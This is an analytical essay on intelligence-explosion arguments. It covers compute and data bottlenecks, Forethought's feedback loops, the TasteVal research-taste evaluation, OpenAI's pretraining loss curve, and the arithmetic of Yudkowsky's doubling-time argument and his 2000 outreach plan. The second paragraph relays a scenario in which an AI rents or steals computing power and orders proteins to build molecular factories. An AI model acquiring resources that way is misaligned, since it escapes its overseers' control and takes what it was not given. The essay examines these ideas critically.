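A process can run no faster than its slowest necessary part allows. In Thorstad's example, nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can speed up without limit and the other tenth cannot speed up at all, so the whole algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. Experiments would limit a fast mind in the same way, because it would have to wait for their results.

Yudkowsky replied that an intelligent agent looks for ways around obstacles. Uranium bricks don't push a control rod back out, but an AI short of computing power could rent more or steal it. In his explosion scenario, the AI first improves its software and acquires more hardware. It then learns to design proteins, orders them from online laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses them to build molecular factories that make faster processors. An AI might in this way avoid waiting years for a new chip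 factory. But every step would have to work, and Yudkowsky himself warned that any detailed scenario adds many assumptions.

Training data may be another bottleneck. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the best public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. An AI that was very good at designing algorithms would therefore have been working on the smaller source of progress. But it could also help select and write training data, and these small experiments may not reflect how the largest models improve.

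### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought divided the intelligence explosion into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods that produce better AI. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. Each round of the software loop takes about three months, because training a leading model takes that long. New chip designs take many months to reach data centres in quantity, and factories take years to build.

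Each loop speeds up over time if doubling the research input more than doubles the output. The researchers call on past human research for their estimates:

| Loop | Doublings of output per doubling of input | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 | About 50% |
| Chip technology | About 5, probably less for thinking alone | About 65% |
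| Chip production | At least 1 if robots can build everything they need | About 80% |

They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three. For these estimates, they assume that AI has already taken over the work, and they leave out regulation and war.

The estimates can be converted into values of p using r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If AI supplies that effort in proportion to its own ability, then p = 2 − 1/r. The central software estimate of r = 1.2 gives p = 1.17, which is enough for an explosion, but the range of 0.4 to 3.6 gives values of p from −0.5 to 1.72. At the bottom of the range, progress would slow sharply after the initial boost from automation. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the software loop would cause an explosion, and it comes from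 a period when people did the research.

Even a loop with p above 1 would eventually reach physical limits and stop. Davidson and colleagues estimated that software could improve by a factor of about ten trillion before then, and chip technology by a further factor of a million. If past trends hold, the software gains would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the chip gains would add another two.

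### Can AI choose its own experiments?

A machine that writes good code but runs pointless experiments would contribute little to its successor. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. It used eight newly written AI research problems, so that no model could have seen a solution. In a similar problem that was not in the test, the researcher has to choose the best 500 million tokens (pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages.

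The model under test described an experiment, a separate AI coding agent ran all the code and reported the results, and the model then decided what to try next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, six times on each problem. They also recruited 24 human experts who worked with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

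The main measure was computing time. A model that reaches an expert's final score in 20 hours of computing time, when the expert needed 40, has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled every 14.0 months before December 2025 and every 3.0 months since then.

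The quality of the models' final results, relative to the experts', doubled every 14.6 months throughout, without speeding up. Both trends can be right because progress on a research problem usually slows towards the end. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, a model that is only slightly better may pass the expert's final score in half the time. The faster trend is evidence that AI is using experiments more efficiently, and weaker evidence that it is making better discoveries.

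The researchers put their result into two existing models of AI progress. In the AI Futures Model, with parameters chosen by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the chance that improving research judgement alone would be enough to make AI research accelerate rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn called these naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

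In the other model, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, each additional point on the ECI must raise effective research effort by about 17% for progress to sustain itself. Cunningham's group estimated the actual increase at about 9%, which would put p below 1, but they had left out research judgement. The TasteVal trend adds about 16% per point to what a given amount of experimental computing can achieve. Including it, progress would sustain itself across most of the range the group considered plausible, but only if AI directed all the experiments and no research money went to people. If a third of the spending still went to people, the condition would hold only in the upper half of that range, and it would fail completely once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

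TasteVal measures one part of the loop, on problems with fast and reliable scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though the sample was too small for this to be statistically significant. They also found no component that was new to the literature in the 540 final submissions they classified, or in about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts. The human experts didn't invent anything on these problems either, so this isn't evidence that the models were less original than people.

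Models seem to be worse at choosing which problem to work on, which the test did not measure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked several models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If AI keeps improving at running experiments but not at choosing problems, people will remain a bottleneck in the loop.

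### A sudden change in OpenAI's models

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The measure, called loss, is lower when a model gives higher probability to the text that comes next.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months after February than in the three years before.

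This could be the early part of an intelligence explosion, with AI helping to build better AI, or it could be a company catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using computing power that had become available in the meantime. On this account the change is a single jump, and k could be well below 1.

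The slow start supports gw's explanation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that pretraining had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training, so part of the sevenfold difference reflects how slow pretraining progress had been. Mowshowitz also reported the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. He doubted this, but noted that the sample of code was small.

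Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. When Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he pointed out that loss doesn't measure reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write working code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of ability did not show the same break in trend. METR hypothesized that models may differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, so better next-token prediction may not bring an equal gain in ability.

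EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported a different acceleration, in which Anthropic's scores on a range of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since that month as before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the increase but had no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist suggested a simpler cause, that Anthropic may have benefited from using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress had accelerated similarly in 2024 when it introduced such models, at a time when AI was not yet much help with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an acceleration on three of four measures and also attributed it to reasoning models.

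The shape of these curves matters more for estimating p than their steepness. In METR's analysis, OpenAI's loss follows one straight line until February 2026 and a steeper one afterwards. We would expect a single change of slope if something had raised c, the overall pace, once. If p were above 1, progress on a suitable scale should keep getting faster. Nobody knows which scale suits loss, since a small reduction may bring a large gain in ability at one level of loss and almost none at another. There is also less than a year of data since the break, which is too little to tell a steeper line from the beginning of a curve.

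## The doubling-time version and its arithmetic

Many people first met the intelligence explosion in a simpler form that deals only with the speed of computers. Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* opens with this version. He announced the essay at 17 in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message to the Extropians' mailing list, and revised it almost five years later as *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001). If computing speeds double every two years, he asked, what happens once "computer-based AIs are doing the research"?

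### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Each doubling takes work by engineers, so Yudkowsky restated the rule as one doubling for every two years of work. If the engineers are AIs running on the computers they design, the rule becomes one doubling for every two subjective years, meaning two years as the AIs experience them.

AIs that match human researchers would take two years to double their speed the first time. At twice the speed, they would do the next two years of work in one calendar year, and the doublings after that would take six months, three months, and so on. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the total time is T, all the doublings after the first take T/2. Then T = 2 + T/2, which gives T = 4 years.

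After ten doublings, the AIs would be 1,024 times as fast as at the start, with 34 hours of the four years left. After twenty, they would be about a million times as fast, with two minutes left. The sixtieth doubling would have to take about a tenth of a billionth of a second, the time light takes to travel three centimetres. Physics would therefore stop the series before it reached infinity, but even a millionfold speedup would be extraordinary.

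The weakest step is the move from calendar years to subjective years. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky pointed out that past data can't test it. Human brains have always run at the same speed, so a law stated in calendar years and one stated in thinking time fit the history of computing equally well. He preferred thinking time because progress in computing comes from research.

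Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, made the argument before the essay did, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Hutter (2012) called it "Solomonoff's law" in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. Solomonoff was much vaguer than the essay about when it would start to apply, and his milestones put human-level AI anywhere between about 2022 and 2076.

The speedup doesn't have to be exponential for the machines to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits Moravec with noticing this. Suppose each generation of machines still takes two subjective years to design, but successive generations run at 1, 4, 9, 16, … times the original speed. The total time is 2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 3.3 years. If the speeds rise only as 1, 2, 3, 4, …, the total time grows without limit and the machines never reach infinite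 speed.

Worley used a similar example in his FAQ, with a single AI in place of a research industry. The AI learns to design processors, designs one twice as fast as its own, starts running on it, and designs the next in half the time. The whole series takes twice as long as the first processor. Worley relied on nanotechnology to manufacture each chip, but admitted that the nanotechnology of the day was not good enough for a very rapid takeoff. He also believed that software mattered more than hardware, though the AI in his example never improves its own program.

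### If each doubling is harder than the last

Yudkowsky's series assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thinking. If each doubling instead needs m times as much thinking as the last, it takes m/2 times as long, because the AIs think twice as fast after each doubling. When m is below 2, the whole series takes 4/(2 − m) years, which is 8 years for m = 1.5 and 40 years for m = 1.9. At m = 2, every doubling takes two years, so the AIs only keep up the old rate. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last.

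The history of chips gives an estimate of m. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research that Thorstad cited. Spread over about 21.5 doublings, that fall means each doubling needed about 1.14 times as much research as the one before. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the same decline as 6.8% a year, or about 1.15 per two-year doubling. With either value, the series adds up to about 4.7 years.

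The fall adds only about eight months to Yudkowsky's four years, because in the essay's model each doubling also doubles the researchers' speed.

But the estimate is for density, and the model depends on speed. The fastest desktop chips now have about three times the clock speed of the 2 GHz chips of 2001, while density is hundreds of times higher. The added density has mostly let chips do more things at once. That lets a company run more AI researchers, but a larger team working in parallel can't always replace one researcher who thinks faster. No one knows, either, whether m would stay near 1.15 as chips approached physical limits.

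Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the same test to software and concludes that software probably improves faster than the required research effort grows. The margin is much smaller than for chips. The group's later central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research, which is equivalent to m = 1.8, with a range for m of about 1.2 to 5.7.

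### If part of the work can't speed up

Yudkowsky's series also assumes that faster thinking shortens the whole cycle. If a tenth of the original two years is factory or testing time that faster thinking can't shorten, every doubling takes at least 0.2 years.

| Doubling | Original series (years) | With 0.2 years fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 | 1.1 |
| 3rd | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 4th | 0.25 | 0.425 |
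| 10th | 0.004 | 0.204 |

After four years, when the original series reaches infinity, this one has completed three doublings and the AIs are eight times as fast. The doubling time then settles at 0.2 years, or five doublings a year. After ten years the AIs are about four billion times as fast as at the start.

The size of the fixed part matters a great deal. If it were half the cycle, the doubling time would settle at one year, and ten years would bring a 256-fold improvement, compared with 32-fold at the ordinary rate. A half is at least as believable as a tenth, because chip designs and factories take so long to produce.

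Ord proved a general version of this result. Growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the feedback loop runs infinitely many times before then, so the time per cycle has to shrink towards zero, and fast enough that the total time stays finite. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. If no cycle can be shorter than some minimum, even a second, growth can't reach infinity by a finite date, however large the improvement per cycle.

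For this reason a shrinking doubling time is not enough to make computing speed infinite in a finite time. Suppose every cycle takes a year, and speed is multiplied by 2 in the first year, by 4 in the second and by 16 in the third. The doubling time falls from a year to six months to three months, halving each cycle as it does in the essay. Yet speed is still finite at the end of every year, because each year adds only one cycle. In the essay each cycle contains one doubling, so the doubling time and the length of a cycle are the same.

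Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum cycle time. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades. If each cycle multiplies ability by a constant factor, he expects growth to accelerate while the cycles get shorter, then settle into a very fast exponential, and finally level off.

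### A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion

Even if the series worked perfectly, it would produce only faster minds. Hutter, an AI theorist at the Australian National University, called a rapid increase in computing resources a "speed explosion" and reserved "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. He asked what each would look like to "insiders", software minds living in a virtual world, and to "outsiders", ordinary people watching.

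If the extra computing power sped up the virtual world and its inhabitants equally, they would not notice any change in their own lives, but they would see the real world outside slow down. In the essay's series every doubling takes two subjective years, so the inhabitants would see the outside world slow to a halt and would live through an infinite future while four years passed there.

Outsiders would see the insiders speed up until their activity was too fast to follow. For a while, outsiders could record it and replay it slowly. But after ten doublings, one day's recording would take 2.8 years to watch at human speed, and eventually the recording equipment would be too slow. Hutter added that efficiently compressed information looks like random noise, so outsiders might not recognise what they saw as intelligence. They could watch safely only if the insiders kept improving a fixed amount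 of hardware. If the insiders kept turning more matter into computers, outsiders would have to compete with them for resources or flee.

Toby Walsh, another AI researcher, made the point about speed more simply. His objection, summarised in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), is that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. Part of the survey's reply is that an emulated human brain would be a much better starting point than a dog's. This is fair, since the AIs in the essay start out as capable as human researchers. A million years of such research in one year would change the world even if people could have come up with each idea themselves.

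Speed is also not entirely separate from intelligence. Hutter observed that if a mind speeds up and its surroundings do not, it has more time to think about each thing it observes and should make better decisions. The benefit may run out once the mind has learned all it can from limited information. It certainly runs out in a simple enough world, such as a game of noughts and crosses, where a perfect player gains nothing from thinking faster.

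### The forecast of 2021 and the later retreat

Yudkowsky ended the essay's opening with a date. In the copy in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), he tells readers to plug in current computing speeds, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw power, "and the numbers match in: 2021". He added that he would like to do it sooner. Taken literally, this means computers would match the brain in 2021 and the four years of doublings would end in 2025.

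The hardware arrived roughly on time. In 2001, Yudkowsky's upper estimate for the brain was 10^17 operations per second, and in 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached about four times that speed. But no AI in 2021 could do a chip researcher's job, and computing speeds did not begin to double in ever shorter times. The forecast failed because having enough computing power did not produce the necessary software.

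Yudkowsky had abandoned the essay long before then. On his website, he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which includes every version of *Staring into the Singularity*. He also says there that the kind of Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", but he gives no specific objection to the doubling argument.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, written during his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky distinguished a real feedback loop from a single improvement. Someone who buys one bond and spends the interest has a little extra to spend each year, but someone who keeps reinvesting the interest gets exponential growth. To test for a loop, he suggested giving the person $10,000 from nowhere and seeing whether their earnings speed up.

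He applied the test to Intel. He guessed that if its engineers had to use computers from ten years ago, or could use ones from ten years in the future, the eighteen-month doubling time would change by only a month or so. In the comments, a former Intel employee disagreed and estimated that chip design would speed up roughly in proportion to computing power. But the commenter added that developing the manufacturing process takes a lot of physical experimentation, much of which would not go any faster and so belongs to the fixed part of the cycle.

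Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers and the rest of the economy ran on Intel's chips. If y is subjective time and t is calendar time, then dy/dt is the speed of the chips, which grows exponentially with y. In suitable units, dy/dt = e^y, and the solution, y = −ln(C − t), becomes infinite at t = C. Because the engineers speed up throughout each cycle, not only at its end, a doubling time of two subjective years makes y infinite after about 2.9 calendar years instead of four.

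This loop passes his test. Chips from six doublings ahead would make everything happen 64 times as fast. If the engineers were already running 256 times as fast as people, a stall in chip technology that lasted ten years for them would take two weeks of calendar time. But he had to assume that robots, sensors and factories sped up along with the engineers.

He said the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic", and not very interesting either, because it "does not deal with smarter minds but merely faster ones". Hanson complained that the model left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved on to "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a mind improves when it uses its gains to improve itself.

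### Why the opening line worked

The argument starts from something anyone who bought a computer in the 1990s had seen. Each step is small, and readers can do the arithmetic in their heads. They only have to imagine a researcher who works faster, without accepting a theory of intelligence or imagining a mind unlike their own. The conclusion is much stranger than the starting point, which makes it easy to remember and repeat.

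Hutter quoted the lines in full and considered the argument behind them the most compelling argument for a singularity. In 2023 the programmer George Hotz, known for unlocking the first iPhone, listed the essay among five links that had shaped his thinking. Both men admired the essay, so their reactions don't show how many readers were unimpressed. Papworth, who wrote about online communities, copied out the opening, though she wasn't sure how it related to her subject. It reminded her of a joke forecast that Elvis impersonators would make up a third of the world's population by 2019.

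Her joke points to a drawback of opening this way. A reader who remembers only the doublings may take the Singularity for a naive extrapolation of Moore's law, and can dismiss it when chips stop getting faster. Yudkowsky said in 1996 that he wanted to drive home the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans. Later in the essay he defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious and what it can invent or comprehend, none of which follows from a faster clock speed. He still thought the line useful enough in 2000 to include advice in *The Plan to Singularity* on when to use it.

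## The 2000 plan for telling different audiences

Yudkowsky advised using the doubling-time line when a writer needed to startle readers and had no room to do it gradually. This advice comes from section 3.3 of *The Plan to Singularity*, which sets out a strategy for telling people about the Singularity. He called the subject "memetics", from "meme", Richard Dawkins's word for an idea that spreads from person to person. The strategy aimed to find people who would help and to avoid making enemies. In January 2000 no group opposed the Singularitarians, and Yudkowsky wanted to keep it that way.

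These aims conflict because an idea dramatic enough to recruit programmers may also frighten the public. Yudkowsky therefore tried to plan what each audience would hear, and in what order.

### Technologists first

In the short term, Yudkowsky wanted founders, funders, writers and exceptionally good programmers. He planned to look for them through the programmers' news site Slashdot, the computer-culture magazine *Mondo 2000* and two science-fiction magazines. He guessed that at least 1,000 people would have to read a piece to produce one useful helper, or about a tenth as many if they were already comfortable with radical technology. The guess is very rough, since he based it on one of his own websites.

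Yudkowsky hoped to convert all of Silicon Valley once the Singularity Institute existed and had a reputation. He called this the "Silicon Crusade", and it would involve articles in *Wired* and well-known supporters such as the open-source advocate Eric S. Raymond. He had given up on approaching such people directly because most of them did not welcome unsolicited contact. They would have to read an article, become interested and get in touch themselves.

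The plan put the general public last. If the Singularitarians could reach the Singularity without its becoming a public policy issue, Yudkowsky wrote, "I think maybe we should." In the easiest case he described, politicians would not interfere, television would ignore the subject, and supercomputer owners would either believe in the project or "turn a blind eye" when the time came to run the final program. In the preface to *The Singularitarian Principles*, he predicted "a madhouse" if the event happened in public and took longer than milliseconds.

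He didn't think secrecy would last, because he considered the idea so powerful that someone else would spread it if the Singularitarians did not. He also thought that waiting for a public row would let opponents speak first. He saw an ethical question in leaving "the average guy" out of humanity's victory, but called it "somewhat moot" because everyone would find out eventually. But people who find out too late have no say in what happens, so this does not answer the question.

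Worley was just as open about the priorities in his FAQ. He wrote that Singularitarians wanted to find people who could help and were not interested in spreading their ideas to everyone, though he expected this to happen naturally. He hoped a reader might go on to work on the seed AI "rather than die a starving artist in some gutter". He meant the FAQ for people who already knew transhumanist ideas, but anyone on the web could read it.

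### Three kinds of text

The strategy depended on the Web. A printed article could now include a web address, so Yudkowsky treated it as the start of a path that readers would leave at different points. Some would lose interest partway through the article. Others would finish it and look no further, and a few would type in the address and follow links from there. He divided texts according to where on this path people would meet them:

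- **First-step documents** are magazine and newspaper articles, television interviews, and any web pages that outside sites link to. Most of their readers have never heard of the Singularity.
- **Second-step documents** are the websites that first-step documents recommend. Their readers were interested, amused or horrified enough to look for more.
- **Third-step documents** are all the other web pages about the Singularity. Their readers are established Singularitarians and newcomers who have kept following links.

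Yudkowsky had not yet rewritten his own essays to fit this scheme, but he had decided where they belonged. His list of questions and answers about the meaning of life would be a first-step document, and *Staring into the Singularity* a second-step one. The third step included the *Plan* itself, his technical design *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and an earlier set of guesses about life after the Singularity. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) had apologised for writing those guesses for people already familiar with the issues.

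*Staring into the Singularity* was a strange choice for the second step because Yudkowsky had written it for committed transhumanists and put in "as much future shock as I could write". "Future shock" is the writer Alvin Toffler's term for the distress people feel when too much changes too quickly. Someone who read a mild magazine article and typed in the address would have gone straight to a claim about infinitely many doublings in four years. Yudkowsky admitted that he had given little thought to how much shock a second-step document should contain.

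### Shock levels

Yudkowsky used a scale he had published in 1999, on a web page called *Future Shock*, to decide what each audience could handle. The scale measures a person's shock level, which is the most radical level of technology they can consider calmly.

| Level | Example technologies | Who is comfortable with them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Technology already in everyday use | The average person, most journalists and politicians |
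| 1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Programmers, scientists, early adopters |
| 2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets, major genetic engineering | The average science-fiction fan |
| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, uploading | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| 4 | The Singularity, godlike minds, the end of life as people know it | Singularitarians |

Yudkowsky's general rule was to avoid jumps of more than two levels. Readers at level 1 could hear about level 3, but only readers at level 2 or above should get a concrete picture of level 4. He doubted that anyone could say much about the Singularity without using level-3 ideas. The general public was at level 0, so he accepted that a jump of three levels might eventually be necessary. He warned that future shock strengthens any reaction, good or bad. A first-step document needed enough of it to make the right people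 curious, but more could be unwise.

Suppose a Singularitarian were writing a 2,500-word article for a programmers' magazine whose readers were mostly at level 1. Following the *Plan*, the writer would describe nanotechnology and AI, and explain that nobody can know what people or machines with enhanced intelligence would do. The article would appeal to at least one emotion, such as the wish to heal the world. It would present the Singularity as an idealistic quest, partly to keep the attention of any level-3 readers, who would already have heard about nanotechnology and AI many times. It would end with a web address.

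The article would leave out the feedback effect behind the intelligence explosion and "Powers", Vinge's word for minds so far above people that they resemble gods. Yudkowsky even wanted to wait until the second or third step to mention that a Singularitarian group existed.

A programmer who read only this article would not learn the feedback argument, which is the central one. AI would look like one powerful invention among several, and the article does not explain why it might go from human level to far beyond it, or why its arrival should matter more than nanotechnology's. The omission is understandable, because the feedback argument is hard to make well in a few paragraphs. But the doubling-time line, which Yudkowsky recommended to writers who were short of space, is also a feedback argument. A writer who used it would give level-1 readers the least careful version of the idea Yudkowsky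 wanted to keep from them.

The advice is also inconsistent about level-2 readers. The two-level rule allows them a concrete picture of level 4, but his instructions for a first-step article leave out Powers for both level-1 and level-2 readers.

### Did anyone test the scale?

The day after announcing the *Plan*, Yudkowsky (2000) summarised the strategy for the Extropians in *Memetics* as ten mock commandments. One was that writers should convey enough future shock for an audience to feel it, but not so much that the audience "runs screaming into the night". Anders Sandberg replied that this was important and that far too many transhumanists missed it. Robert Bradbury, another subscriber, joked that the rule took half the fun out of it.

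One subscriber, who had written for the public for decades, disagreed with the advice to be direct. In their experience, most readers "smirk and flip the page" when a writer bluntly announces what transhumanists take for granted. Someone, evidently Yudkowsky, replied by asking whether the writer had ever seen anyone do this, and whether the limit was one shock level or two. These were fair questions, but they applied equally to the *Plan*. Its two-level rule was also a guess, because nobody had measured how readers responded to jumps of different sizes.

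By October 2000, Yudkowsky complained, nearly everyone was using his scale to measure what fascinated them, though he had meant it to measure what no longer shocked them. By his definition, he joked, New Age believers were at about level −3, since pyramids could still impress them. He generally let audiences decide what a term meant, so he thought he should probably revise the page to match. But the two-level rule works only with the original meaning. Many people are both fascinated by nanotechnology and afraid of it, and a writer who put them at level 3 because of their fascination would give them level-4 material too soon.

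The Foresight Institute kept closer to the original in its notice, asking readers which level they could face with "calm acceptance". It called the scale, or one very like it, a key tool of "memetic engineering" and suggested that careful wording could move people up. It added that no level was necessarily the correct one, but it described no way to move people down.

*shock levels are point estimates*, a later post on the website LessWrong, argues that the scale exists only because people reason badly about the future. It observes that people's shock levels mostly rise as they learn more. But if a shock level is an estimate of how much technology will change, a rational person who expects to raise it later should raise it now.

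The post attributes this to people imagining only the single most likely future. In its example, an ignorant forecaster gives each of four conceivable technologies (molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion) a 20% chance of arriving within a century. A better-informed forecaster gives them 70%, 8%, 1% and 1%, respectively. Both sets of chances add up to 0.8, so both forecasters should expect the same number of new technologies on average. But if each imagines a future containing only the technologies with a better than even chance, the ignorant forecaster imagines none and the informed one imagines molecular manufacturing. The ignorant forecaster then seems to be at level 0 and the informed one at level 3.

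The ignorant forecaster's picture is misleading even by their own figures. If the four chances are independent, there is a 41% chance (0.8^4) that none of the technologies arrives, so at least one is more likely than not to arrive. The post makes an exception for level 4, which is about the consequences of one technology, superhuman intelligence.

Several readers replied that the scale is about feelings, not beliefs. Someone who stands at the edge of a cliff every day for a month can rationally predict being less afraid of heights by the end. They are right about the scale as Yudkowsky defined it, but this also means that calm acceptance of an idea is not evidence that the idea is true or safe, just as losing a fear of cliffs does not make cliffs less dangerous.

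In his FAQ, Worley tells transhumanists who ask what to do about being scared that they may have "mild future shock", which should pass. He urges those with honest concerns to help make the necessary technologies safe rather than block the Singularitarians' work. The first answer shows a risk of thinking in shock levels: a writer can treat an objection as a symptom of shock when the reader may have understood the idea and found a good reason to be afraid.

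### Emotion and quotation

Yudkowsky knew that technical people distrusted emotional appeals, and told those who were afraid to be emotional to "get over it". He argued that emotions can be valid, and that enthusiasm about saving the world, for example, is rational. He said writers should appeal only to emotions they act on themselves.

He wanted writers to choose appeals that suited their audience's existing opinions. Many people had learned to regard immortality and unlimited wealth as unnatural, so a first article should lead with knowledge and an end to the suffering of the poor. It should also convey the courage to face the unknown and the "holiness" of creating a mind "unmarred by hate". He advised against attacking superstition, because readers would not give up their moral views just because a stranger told them to. Television was an easier target, so if someone mentioned the Borg,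 the machine-like villains of *Star Trek*, a writer could suggest that humanity's fate shouldn't depend on fifty years of bad TV.

He also opposed feigning disbelief when writing about the subject. He thought readers would take it seriously if asked to, and that writers who hid behind jokes would lose their intended audience without reassuring anyone already frightened.

Writers also had to expect journalists to quote any sentence or paragraph out of context. Yudkowsky had learned this from a friendly author who quoted one of his exciting conclusions without the reasoning behind it. He thought popular books often repeat the whole argument just before a chapter's climax because people quote the last paragraphs. A careful reader can follow a difficult argument but can't repeat all of it to friends. A first-step document therefore had to be simple and mild enough that its highlights would not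 cause panic when retold in any order.

He did not want writers to cut necessary statements for fear of misquotation. He also saw no point in toning down the advanced websites, because opponents would accuse the Singularitarians of plotting to end humanity whether or not they admitted to it. Lazy journalists would probably stop at the first-step documents, while diligent ones would read further and reach their own conclusions.

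Yudkowsky also wrote a short guide for the Institute, *Singularity Writing Advice*. It later appeared on the Accelerating Future wiki, and LessWrong members were still looking for it and recommending it years later.

### "Invariance under the whole story"

Leaving things out to make a good impression can easily become dishonest. To prevent this, Yudkowsky proposed a rule he called "invariance under the whole story". A first-step document may omit details and understate the scale of events, but its reasoning, hopes, fears, benefits and risks must still hold when the reader learns the rest.

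He gave two tests. Someone who goes on to read the whole story shouldn't feel that the first document was a lie. The writer must not make any statement they don't believe, or invoke any emotion they wouldn't judge fit for their own use.

His example was an article about a few people with enhanced intelligence who stay roughly human and help the world through scientific discoveries. The article fails the second test because Yudkowsky did not believe it. He expected AIs to become Powers and rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule. It also fails the first test, because readers would later learn that, in his words, "I planned to take apart the world on the molecular level" and realise he had never believed the milder picture.

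His solution was to be vague. If the article says only that smarter minds would help, each reader will imagine whatever help they can accept. Readers who later find out what the author really expects will think they had pictured it badly rather than feel deceived.

### When ordering becomes withholding

Yudkowsky acknowledged that serious journalists considered it a form of lying to give a partial account designed to make a better impression. He wrote that this view would have been hard to argue with in 1990, but he thought the Web had changed the situation because readers could now get from an article to everything it left out, including the caveats.

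There is a good case for his position. Every introduction leaves things out, and physics teachers don't begin with relativity. A magazine article has no room for every objection, and someone who meets the strangest conclusion first may reject it without looking at the reasons. Yudkowsky also hid very little, since the *Plan* was on the Web, where any journalist could read the whole strategy, including the passages about avoiding public attention and working around regulation.

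But his defence works only for readers who follow the links, and by his own guess at most one reader in a thousand would become a helper. Some others would read further out of curiosity, but most people would read only the article. About half of American adults did not use the Internet in 2000, so many magazine readers could not easily have looked up the missing parts. His first test depends on how people feel after reading everything, and most of those people would have liked the first article.

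The reason for an omission matters too. Yudkowsky postponed the more alarming material partly to prevent opposition, whereas a physics teacher postpones relativity because students aren't ready for it, not to stop them from objecting. When the page-flipping subscriber objected to his commandments, Yudkowsky asked in reply whether those readers were people he cared about or people "I'd rather stayed in the dark". The article would have been the main chance for such people to learn about a plan that affected them.

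In a later essay, *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky himself gave a reason to doubt mild descriptions of the future. He imagined bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but the changes would also amaze, disgust and frighten him. If real improvements affect an outsider that way, a description of the Singularity that frightens nobody probably omits something important.

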